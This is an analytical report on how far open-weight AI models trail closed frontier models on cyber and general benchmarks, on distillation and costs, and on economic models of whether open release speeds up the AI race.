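AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (summer 2026) compares individual models on cybersecurity tasks. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require an expert with ten years' experience.

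GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open-weight models did less well on the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few simulated networks.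 It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it cannot follow a long plan. But a real intrusion is a long sequence of steps, so the longer lag is probably more relevant to an attack that a model carries out alone.

The narrowing since 2025 may not last. GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 greatly extended what models could do in April, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model on cyber tasks when it came out but was still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The two institutes' findings are compatible, because a model only four months behind can still be much weaker if the frontier moved a long way in that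 time.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October, a cyber version of the ECI put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the leader. A model that far behind can still be dangerous. GLM-5.3 could take security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### One model, several lags

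The measured gap between open-weight and closed models depends heavily on the test, and GLM-5.2 is an example. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb, matches each record-setting open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with the earliest closed model that had the same score. Epoch AI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 152.7 on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had in the May data.

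| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Open lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| ECI, comparing central scores (Epoch AI) | GPT-5, the leader until November 2025 | About 7 months |

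Part of the difficulty is that every figure in the table measures how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Researchers nearly always report the backward-looking lag because the forward-looking one has to be forecast.

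A backward-looking average of the lag can differ greatly from the current lag after a jump in closed models' abilities. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on several benchmarks 4.3 months after o1-preview came out, so an observer in January 2025 could reasonably have concluded that open models were about four months behind. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code, open models had still not matched the o1 advance after 11 months. Those 11 months do not enter a backward-looking average until some open-weight model closes the gap. The same could be true now of the abilities Mythos Preview introduced.

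The lag drops when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind by central scores when it was released, and more than six months behind when Epoch's study period ended on 28 May.

The measured gap also depends on which models count as open. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* ranked Kimi K3 first among open models when Moonshot had so far only promised to publish its weights. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3.7-Max closed. That model scored slightly higher on the ECI than GLM-5.2 and came out four weeks earlier. It belongs in a comparison of Chinese and American developers but not in one of open-weight and closed models, and people often confuse the two comparisons.

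### Public and private tests

Developers can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, or on similar ones, by accident or on purpose. The model's score then rises more than its general ability. Developers have much less opportunity to do this with a private benchmark, because the testers keep its questions secret.

*How far behind are open models?* measures the lag on 17 benchmarks, 8 of them private. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each one, which gives about 110 measurements. In 2026 the lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. On both kinds it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

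The lag of eight to ten months is not directly comparable with Epoch's four. Epoch looks for the most recent frontier model that an open-weight model has matched, but the threshold method also counts lower scores that closed models had passed long before. For example, Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to cross one threshold, ten months after a closed model did, although Kimi K2.5 as a whole was less than ten months behind. The comparison between public and private tests is fairer because it uses the same method for both.

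Some of the private tests may exaggerate the lag. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. Testers send the private ARC-AGI questions to closed models through the developers' own services, which gives the developers a chance to see them. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI account for four of the eight private benchmarks. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, whose faulty set-ups can lower a model's score. Benchmarks also usually include more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early through a slightly lucky score.

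Other biases make the lag look too short. Epoch cannot score a closed model that its developer keeps for internal use, and developers reported many of the public benchmark scores themselves.

The private-test result is probably right in direction, but its size is uncertain. The WeirdML finding supports it, since one person runs every model on that benchmark with the same software. A test that few developers would have thought to prepare for also supports it. Models looked at 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and reasoned about the assembly, and Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind.

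In April 2026, Artificial Analysis scored the best open-weight models at 54 on its Intelligence Index and GPT-5.5 at 60 (*Recent open weights model launches*, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, suspected that the index did not represent the true frontier and made open models look closer than they were. He expected them to stay close mainly in coding, where training data are public and a computer can check the answers. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to tests with hidden questions "to prevent gaming". Such a change can widen the measured gap even if the models stay the same.

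Six months is a reasonable estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on well-known tests. The lag is probably longer on work that developers cannot prepare for. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is at the short end of the range.

### Why followers catch up

Even a lag of eight months is short given how much less the followers spend. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A follower can compensate by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models, but only its own inventions can take it past the frontier. Each of these narrows the gap only if the leaders gain less from it.

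Ho doubts that followers invent new methods faster than leaders do. His reasons are that testing a new method takes a lot of computing power, the richest companies can pay for the best researchers, and those companies produced most of the famous advances, including reasoning models.

Developers can sometimes copy an AI system quickly, even with little public information about it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months. Competitors can learn from a closed commercial launch that a method works and is worth their effort, even if the developer publishes nothing about it.

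The history of language models helps to explain why the lag shrinks and grows. Cloutier and colleagues divide it into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). In each era, a frontier company gets ahead with a new approach, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. DeepSeek's results around the turn of 2025 fit this account. By yaroslavvb's count, DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, the widest gap he recorded. R1 came out less than a month later and matched a model that was only 4.3 months old. The two figures come from different tests, but such a large change within a month is easier to explain if DeepSeek reproduced one important method than if its research improved generally.

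Even a company that understood a rival's method on launch day would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, and the rival would keep improving its own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still have to find out what works, even when they copy rivals.

Estimates of training computation give a rough idea of how much less the open-weight models needed. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10^25 arithmetic operations and training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 1.8 points lower, so Moonshot got close with about an eleventh of the computation. Ho estimates 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and 4 × 10^25 for o1, a tenfold difference.

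These ratios overstate what a company saves by following. The figures for the closed models are guesses. The ratios also count only the final training, not failed experiments or, if the follower used distillation, the cost of the teacher model. Training methods also improve for everyone, so OpenAI could probably have trained a model as good as GPT-5 more cheaply in January 2026 than in August 2025.

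### The evidence on distillation

Distillation is the method that most clearly favours followers, because a leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek demonstrated this openly by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The table gives their scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Size is the number of parameters used at each step.

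| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student model kept almost all of R1's ability on MATH but scored nearly a third lower than R1 in science. Ho calculates that distillation reduced the computation needed for a given score by several times on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A developer can therefore copy one narrow skill with very little computation but needs much more to copy broad knowledge.

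There is less evidence on how much distillation improves broad ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its development, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in data. Ho guesses that distillation can make up for much but not all of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models without permission. Ho estimates that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Lambert thought 100 billion could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and even an accurate count of the Claude outputs collected would not show how much those outputs contributed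 to the finished models' ability.

Google has made a similar complaint. Someone allegedly prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to learn how it worked, Fast Company Middle East reports. To yield 4 billion tokens, 100,000 answers would have to average 40,000 tokens each, the length of a short book. The campaign was probably too small to copy Gemini's reasoning in general, though it could have helped with a particular skill.

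Distillation has limits that more data would not remove. A model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts to reason well in many different settings, so a follower still has to build the training environments and pay to run them. A leading developer can also prevent competitors from distilling its best model by keeping it internal or selling it only to chosen customers.

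### Price and hardware

As a capability spreads, it usually becomes cheaper. AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is five months newer, cost $0.28, about 45 times less. In another pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, a saving of only 60 per cent. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

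These comparisons use advertised prices, which include different profit margins and may not reflect what the computing costs. They also leave out the tasks that the cheaper model fails. DeepSeek V4-Pro is cheap for the tasks it can do, but it got much less far than the leading models in the long simulated attack.

The most capable open-weight models are no longer especially cheap to use. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, close to the $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and DeepSeek V4 Pro $0.04. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, up from $4 for Kimi K2.6.

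Kimi K3 is expensive partly because it is large. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 753 billion for GLM-5.2. Moonshot divided many of these parameters into 896 blocks called experts. The model uses only 16 experts for each token, and an estimated 50 billion parameters in all. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them in memory.

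Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1,400 gigabytes. A top graphics card for home computers has 32 gigabytes, so holding the weights alone would require 44 of them. A university department, a company or a government can rent suitable servers, but a hobbyist in practice depends on a hosting company, which can monitor what its customers do. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a home graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. Organisations can thus run an open-weight equivalent of a leading closed model about half a year after its release, and individuals can run one on their own machines some months after that.

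### Why a short lag does not mean a faster frontier

The open lag measures how quickly capability spreads, and it can shrink without any advance at the frontier, as it did when DeepSeek released R1. It can also change for reasons unrelated to technical progress, such as developers' decisions about whether to publish weights. Ho points out that Alibaba has been moving towards closed releases and that Meta has wavered over whether to publish its next models. If the main Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the open lag would start to grow immediately, even if frontier progress continued as before.

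A short lag also doesn't show that open release lets followers catch up. Followers can copy a closed product by using it, and they can distil a closed model through paid access. Qwen3.7-Max, whose weights Alibaba kept private, was about as close to the frontier as the open-weight GLM-5.2. Without open-weight models, there might still be many followers, all selling closed models.

Followers could speed up progress at the frontier by inventing something that the leaders then use. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and richer companies can easily adopt such work once it is published. Ho expects ideas to flow in both directions, and says that catching up makes it easier for a follower to overtake the leaders later. But he also believes that most major advances come from the companies with the most computing power. If so, the leaders probably learn less from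 the followers than the followers learn from them. The larger effect on the frontier would have to come from how the leaders react to having competitors so close behind, and measuring the lag cannot reveal that reaction.

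## Formal models of competition and open release

How a leading developer reacts to a close follower depends on what it wants, what it knows and how it earns money. Formal models make specific assumptions about these factors and derive the conditions under which open release would speed up or slow down AI development. They cannot show how large the effect would be in practice.

### Taylor's pricing model

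In 2024 the researcher Jessica Taylor argued that open models probably do not make AI companies race harder and may make them race less. In her model, one company sells a closed model to identical customers, who can also use the best open model for free. A customer will therefore pay only for what the closed model adds. If the open model cost x to train, the closed model cost y, and f gives the daily value of a model based on its training cost, the company can charge each customer f(y) − f(x) a day.

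Suppose the open model is worth $10 a day to a customer, the company's current model $14, and a possible upgrade $20. The company earns $4 a day per customer now and would earn $10 with the upgrade, so the upgrade adds $6. The table shows what happens as the open model improves.

| Value of the open model | Earned with the current model | Earned with the upgrade | What the upgrade adds |
|---|---|---|---|
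| $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |
| $12 | $2 | $8 | $6 |
| $14 | $0 | $6 | $6 |
| $16 | $0 | $4 | $4 |
| $20 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Up to $14, a better open model reduces the company's earnings by the same amount whether or not it upgrades, so its incentive to upgrade doesn't change. Above $14, the current model earns nothing, so further improvements in the open model reduce only what the upgrade would earn, which weakens the incentive.

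Improvements the company expects have the same effect. Suppose it is planning for 100 days and knows that the open model will rise from $10 to $16 after day 40. Without the upgrade, it earns $4 a day for 40 days and then nothing, for a total of $160 per customer. With the upgrade, it earns $10 a day for 40 days and $4 a day for the next 60, for a total of $640. The upgrade adds $480, compared with the $600 it would have added if the open model had stayed at $10.

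Taylor concluded that better open models either leave the incentive to race unchanged or reduce it. She found this unsurprising, because patents and copyright exist to make invention profitable, and free copies reduce that profit. She also listed much of what her model leaves out and asked people who disagreed which economic assumptions they would change.

### Running costs and cheaper research

Taylor ignored the cost of running a model, which she took to be small compared with revenue, but this omission matters little. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that the cost of running a model grows with its sales even when the weights are free. But if the open and closed models cost the same to run, the customer pays that cost either way, and the company's profit is still the difference in value between the two. Open models reduce that profit further only if they are cheaper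 to run, and the most capable ones, such as Kimi K3, are only slightly cheaper.

A more serious omission is that open weights may make the next closed model cheaper to build. Suppose the upgrade costs the equivalent of $5 a day per customer. When the open model is worth $10, upgrading adds $6 of revenue, for a profit of $1. When the open model is worth $16, upgrading adds only $4, for a loss of $1. But if the company learned enough from the open model to build the upgrade for $2, it would make a profit of $2, more than in the first case. Open release therefore strengthens the incentive to upgrade when it cuts the cost of the next model by more than it cuts the revenue the upgrade adds.

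There is some evidence that open release helps researchers. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) combines publication records with GitHub data and finds that research activity among people working on language models rose significantly after Meta released LLaMA. More research activity does not necessarily produce a better frontier model, though. Companies also need expertise to use what others publish, and Bostrom notes that firms do open research partly to build this "absorptive capacity", the skill to keep up with the state of the art. The leading developers have plenty of it but less to learn from others, so most of the benefit probably goes to followers.

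*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) builds this asymmetry into a model of a leader and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader, but it loses the second source if it overtakes the leader.

Taylor's model also treats the quality of the free alternative as given, but this may depend on what the closed developer sells. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a competitor that pays for the outputs it uses to distil an incumbent's model. More outputs improve the copy, with diminishing returns, but it never equals the original. When the incumbent's price is low, the competitor buys more outputs as the price rises, because it must offer similar quality to win customers. Above a certain price, it buys fewer, because it can win customers by charging less than the incumbent.

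Sen and colleagues hold the incumbent's quality fixed, so their model does not show whether distillation discourages the incumbent from building something better. Judging by Taylor's numbers, it probably would. If selling the $20 upgrade let a competitor raise the value of its free model from $10 to $15, the company would soon earn $5 instead of $10, only $1 more than it earns today. The company could avoid this by keeping the upgrade for internal use, and the frontier would then advance without any release.

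### Companies that must upgrade to survive

Readers of Taylor's argument objected that a company may care about more than profit. It may prefer not to advance the frontier but also want to stay in business. Suppose it has fixed costs of $3 a day per customer for staff and computing power, and the upgrade would cost another $4.

| Value of the open model | Profit without the upgrade | Profit with the upgrade |
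|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | $3 |
| $12 | −$1 | $1 |
| $16 | −$3 | −$3 |

When the open model is worth $10, a cautious company can decline to upgrade and still make a profit. At $12 it has to upgrade or close. At $16 it loses money even if it upgrades. A company that cares only about profit gains $2 by upgrading at either $10 or $12, so Taylor's conclusion holds for it. The open model speeds up only a company that was holding back, and only when upgrading is the only way that company can stay in business.

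The objection holds only if the company faces a threshold such as bankruptcy. If its caution just made each dollar from a more advanced model worth slightly less to it, open models would affect its choice between upgrading and waiting in much the same way as before.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a reason to take the threshold seriously. In its model, a company's earnings depend on how much better its AI is than its competitors', so even a market leader quickly loses value if it stops improving. Closed rivals produce this "Red Queen" effect even without open models. The model does not show that leading developers are near bankruptcy, and a company whose investors will cover its losses can survive for years below the threshold.

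The same investors weaken Taylor's case that thin margins slow the race. One reader remarked that successful founders tend to be very confident that they will succeed. They may keep paying for larger models long after expected profits have fallen, while free competitors push them to stay ahead. Prestige could also speed up the race, since a developer that wants to be known for the best open model, but would otherwise be happy to wait, will release its next one sooner if a competitor overtakes it.

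### Governments

A government may respond to an open model quite differently from a company. The release makes catching up easier for both, but it also reduces what a company can charge, and a government that wants military or political power does not depend on sales. In an example from the discussion of Taylor's model, the Chinese government thinks it is too far behind in AI to catch up, so it spends its money on protecting itself from other countries' AI. When an open model brings its researchers close to the state of the art, it decides that racing is worthwhile.

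The claim that states will race harder requires a further assumption about what they want. If the first country to get far enough ahead could dominate the others, a government might spend heavily for a chance at that lead. But an open model makes that lead harder to get, since every other country gets the same help. Open release is most likely to bring a government that had given up back into the race, and it could discourage one that hoped to pull far ahead.

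### Competition between several developers

Taylor's model has only one closed developer. She noted that two developers with equivalent models would undercut each other until neither made a profit. In reality, developers differ enough to avoid this, for example because one's model is better at programming. Still, a closed rival can make an open model irrelevant to the price. If two companies each have a model worth $14 and compete fiercely, neither can charge for it. The first to build a model worth $20 can then charge the $6 difference, whether the open model is worth $10 or $12.

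In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues modelled how competition affects innovation in industries where two firms advance step by step and the one behind must catch up before it can lead. When the firms are level, fiercer competition reduces their current profits by more than it reduces the profits they would earn by getting ahead, so both have more reason to innovate. Aghion and colleagues call this escaping competition. When one firm is behind, fiercer competition reduces the reward for catching up, so that firm has less reason to try.

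The numbers above illustrate both effects. Suppose two level companies compete gently and earn $2 each, while a company alone in front earns $6. Getting ahead is worth $4 and catching up is worth $2. If competition becomes fierce and level companies earn nothing, getting ahead is worth $6 and catching up is worth nothing. Aghion and colleagues therefore predicted that more competition would raise innovation up to a point and then lower it, and found this pattern in British patent data.

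This formal model would predict that more competition speeds up AI development among several companies with equally good models, as at the frontier in late 2026, but slows it at a company hoping to join them from behind. An open model several months behind the frontier puts more pressure on the trailing company, since customers can most easily replace that company's product with the open model.

In Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 work, challengers have a stronger motive to innovate than leaders. She assumed that the timing of an invention is uncertain and that the invention is good enough to take over the market. For example, a leader already earning $4 gains only $6 from an invention that brings in $10, but a challenger with no income gains the full $10. An open model worth $14 would reduce the leader's current profit to zero and the income from the invention to $6 for either company. The leader's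 incentive to innovate would stay the same, but the challenger's would fall.

In Habibi's theoretical model, good open models likewise deter smaller firms from building their own. Both small and large firms may find it profitable to develop a new model while the best open one is mediocre, but once it is good, only larger firms do, because they can use a better model in many of their own products. Open release would therefore let more people build on existing models but reduce the number of companies paying to develop new ones.

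### Who chooses to publish

The developers most willing to publish open models may be those with the least to lose. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) analyse a race in which companies or countries each choose whether to open or close their models. Opening a model brings its developer outside contributions, reputation and easier recruitment, but it also helps the other teams. Each team wants to maximise its own progress minus that of its best rival.

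A team should open its model when its own gain from opening is at least as large as the resulting improvement in its best rival's position. Opening may change which rival is best, so a small change in the teams' starting progress, the gain from opening or the benefit to rivals can change the decision. Mladenovic and colleagues look for pure Nash equilibria, in which each team makes a definite choice and no team would do better by changing only its own.

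Suppose three teams start with scores of 10, 8 and 5, and any team that opens its model gains 1. If the leader opens, each rival gains 2, which would cut its lead from 2 to 1, so it stays closed. The other teams have less to teach. If the second team opens, the leader gains 0.5 and the third team gains 1. If the third team opens, each of the others gains 0.5. Both of these teams do better by opening. The three teams finish at 11, 9.5 and 7, and none of them would gain by changing its choice.

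In this example, the frontier moves from 10 to 11 and the lead falls from 2 to 1.5, which are the two effects that worry safety researchers. If the leader learned nothing from its rivals' models, the frontier would stay at 10 and the lead would fall from 2 to 0.5.

Mladenovic and colleagues prove that finding out whether there is an equilibrium in which anyone publishes is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of teams grows. A standard solver can handle a few teams. If teams can also publish only part of a model, such as its weights, an equilibrium always exists.

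Habibi's data on major releases fit the prediction that leaders stay closed. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish a new model for every 10 points, on a 100-point scale, by which it beat the best open one. Safety concerns, which tend to grow with capability, could also produce this pattern. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that openness need not fall steadily as a developer's position strengthens. If customers become skilled at using its particular model, the developer can reveal more without losing them.

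None of this shows that publishing speeds up the race, because Mladenovic and colleagues assume that openness adds to progress. They also assume that each team's own research proceeds at a fixed rate, so a team cannot spend more when a rival catches up or less when its profits fall. Finally, they measure the benefit to society by total scientific progress, which someone worried about the time for safety research would dispute.

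### Faster progress and a tighter race

In a 2017 paper, Bostrom treats faster progress and a tighter race as separate dangers. He argues that openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could narrow the gap between competitors just as someone is about to build advanced AI. This would raise the chance that winning is "incompatible with using any safety method that incurs a delay or limits performance", even if openness did not make advanced AI arrive any sooner. However, he expected openness about safety methods and developers' goals to be beneficial.

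Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this argument mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

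Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is then also the rival's chance of avoiding disaster and so its expected payoff. If the rival lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The rival has no reason to overtake if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose safety as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

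If e is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.2 leaves an 80 per cent chance. An open release that helps the follower more than the leader can therefore double the chance of disaster without advancing the frontier. But if e is 0.2, a lead of 0.2 is enough for full safety, so the harm from a tighter race depends on how much the competitors fear each other's success.

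*Racing to the precipice* also finds that extra teams can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill, and that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other. The second result counts against the common view that transparency makes races safer, but it comes from a model of a single race, in which a team that discovers a rival close behind can respond only by cutting its own safety. Competitors who interact repeatedly may use the same information to slow down together.

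*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices depended on their position in the race and on what their opponent did. This is limited evidence, because the race was short, each player risked only its own loss, and the researchers had not planned the key analyses in advance. If the result holds for real developers, helping a trailing developer catch up could make it more careful, but would also reduce the leader's room for safety.

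Commercial competition can also reward some kinds of safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that build products on an AI model bear the cost when it fails, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition between these businesses generally leads the model's provider to invest more in safety. This result applies to harms whose costs fall on the provider's customers, but a loss of control over superintelligence would mostly harm other people.

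### Races in which everyone shares the danger

Companies have a selfish reason to slow down if a disaster would destroy them too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs competing for commercial leadership under this threat during what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety knowledge time to build up but also prolongs exposure to dangerous systems.

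Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. If a common rule sets the pace for everyone, the answer is r, the monthly rate at which the labs discount future profits. For N labs that choose separately, it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where π is the prize for leadership as a share of the industry's total value and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning it. The first term has an N because each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second term is the pull of the prize.

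With three labs, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 per cent a month, 33 times what it would be under a common rule. Adding a fourth lab raises the hurdle to 10.6 per cent and shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to 14.6. So if the spread of commercial AI attracts another frontier competitor, the model predicts a faster race.

Open release has the opposite effect in its ideal form, in which every lab publishes its capability findings at once. All labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. Each lab's research brings the arrival date and the danger forward for everyone in the same proportion, and no lab gains a private advantage by adding to the shared risk. The labs slow to the pace a common rule would set, and the takeoff period stretches to 69 months.

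This result applies only weakly to existing open-weight models. Developers usually publish the weights but not all their findings, and the leading developers keep their best research private. Gan accepts that delays and private research restore part of the competition, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which he leaves out of his analysis. Releasing a model that trails the frontier by six months does not stop any company from getting ahead, and if the release helps another company reach the frontier, it adds a competitor without removing the reward for leading.

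The numbers are also illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months, and a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at that speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then sets κ so that three racing labs choose that speed. The effect of a fourth lab depends on his assumption that extra labs do not add to the total danger at a given pace. If each lab adds its own fixed danger, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three labs, and each lab may slow down as more join. The total danger still rises in the cases he calculates.

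*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how much restraint depends on trust. In its model, two firms can stop development at any time and continue to profit from what they have built. They almost always stop if each can see immediately that the other has stopped and both are confident that the other is rational. If trust is low, they race until a disaster happens. The model has only two firms, and open weights would add developers whom neither could watch or trust.

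*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that both risk disaster when capability gets ahead of safety, which improves at a steady rate. Racing is the only stable outcome if the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the firms' current profits are low. If these are high, the firms pace themselves, and at intermediate levels either outcome is possible. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms hide new capabilities until they release them.

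The role of current profits in this model provides an argument against Taylor's conclusion. Open models make AI less profitable, which in Taylor's model can only weaken the incentive to race. But lower profits also leave a company with less to lose in a disaster, an effect Taylor's model omits because it includes no danger. Free competitors could therefore give a developer that takes the danger seriously less reason to be cautious, even as they reduce the reward for speed.

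### Whether AI development is an arms race

Companies can race even when racing does not benefit them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that AI is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for the one who does it. She compares AI developers to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, which would not be a chess tournament even though they are playing chess.

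Grace also compares AI competition to cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse may hold treasure or hostile soldiers, and a city that knows only that its neighbours are pulling horses in has no good reason to want the biggest one. Grace makes this distinction because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless.

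Her argument corresponds to low enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a rival's safe success is much better than a disaster and even a team with a narrow lead can take full safety precautions. It does not prove that real competition is like this, since a company that expects AI to be controllable, or a government that fears conquest, may still do best by going fast. But it means behaviour is poor evidence of incentives. An open release could make rivals hurry because they believe they are in a race, even if Taylor is right that it gives them no financial reason to.

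### Assumptions that determine the direction of the effect

| What the answer depends on | Open release speeds up the frontier if | It slows the frontier or leaves it unchanged if |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on research | Open models cut the cost of the next frontier model by more than they cut its revenue | The leaders learn little from weaker models |
| Caution among leaders | A developer was holding back and now must upgrade to survive | The developer was already going as fast as was profitable |
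| New competitors | Weights allow another company or state to reach the frontier | Free models make it unprofitable to enter |
| Timing and completeness | Developers publish late and keep their best research private, so the prize for leading remains while the number of rivals grows | Everyone publishes all capability findings at once |
| Source of money | Governments or confident investors pay for the race | Developers depend on what customers will pay |
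| Fear of disaster | Developers fear disaster, and lower profits leave them with less to lose | Developers ignore the danger and respond only to expected profits |

Two of these assumptions probably matter most for the open-weight models of 2026, which trail the frontier by several months. If closed rivals already set the price of frontier models, as they do when several are equally good, an open model does little to change a leader's incentive to upgrade. It would then affect the pace of development mainly through new competitors. That effect could be small among companies, which have to recover the cost of a frontier model from customers who have a free alternative, and larger among governments, which don't have to recover it.

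## What happened after major releases

Competitors may respond to a major release by launching a model they already have, starting research they would otherwise have left for later, publishing weights of their own, or asking a government to restrict the newcomer. Starting research earlier can change when a capability first exists, while launching an existing model earlier changes only when the public sees the capability, unless the launch attracts attention and money that lead to more research.

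### GPT-3 and its imitators

OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, in a paper in May 2020. It kept the weights private but soon offered access over the internet. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier found that DeepMind built a better model, Gopher, within seven months. No one shared the weights of an equally good model for 23 months, until Meta let researchers apply to download OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3.

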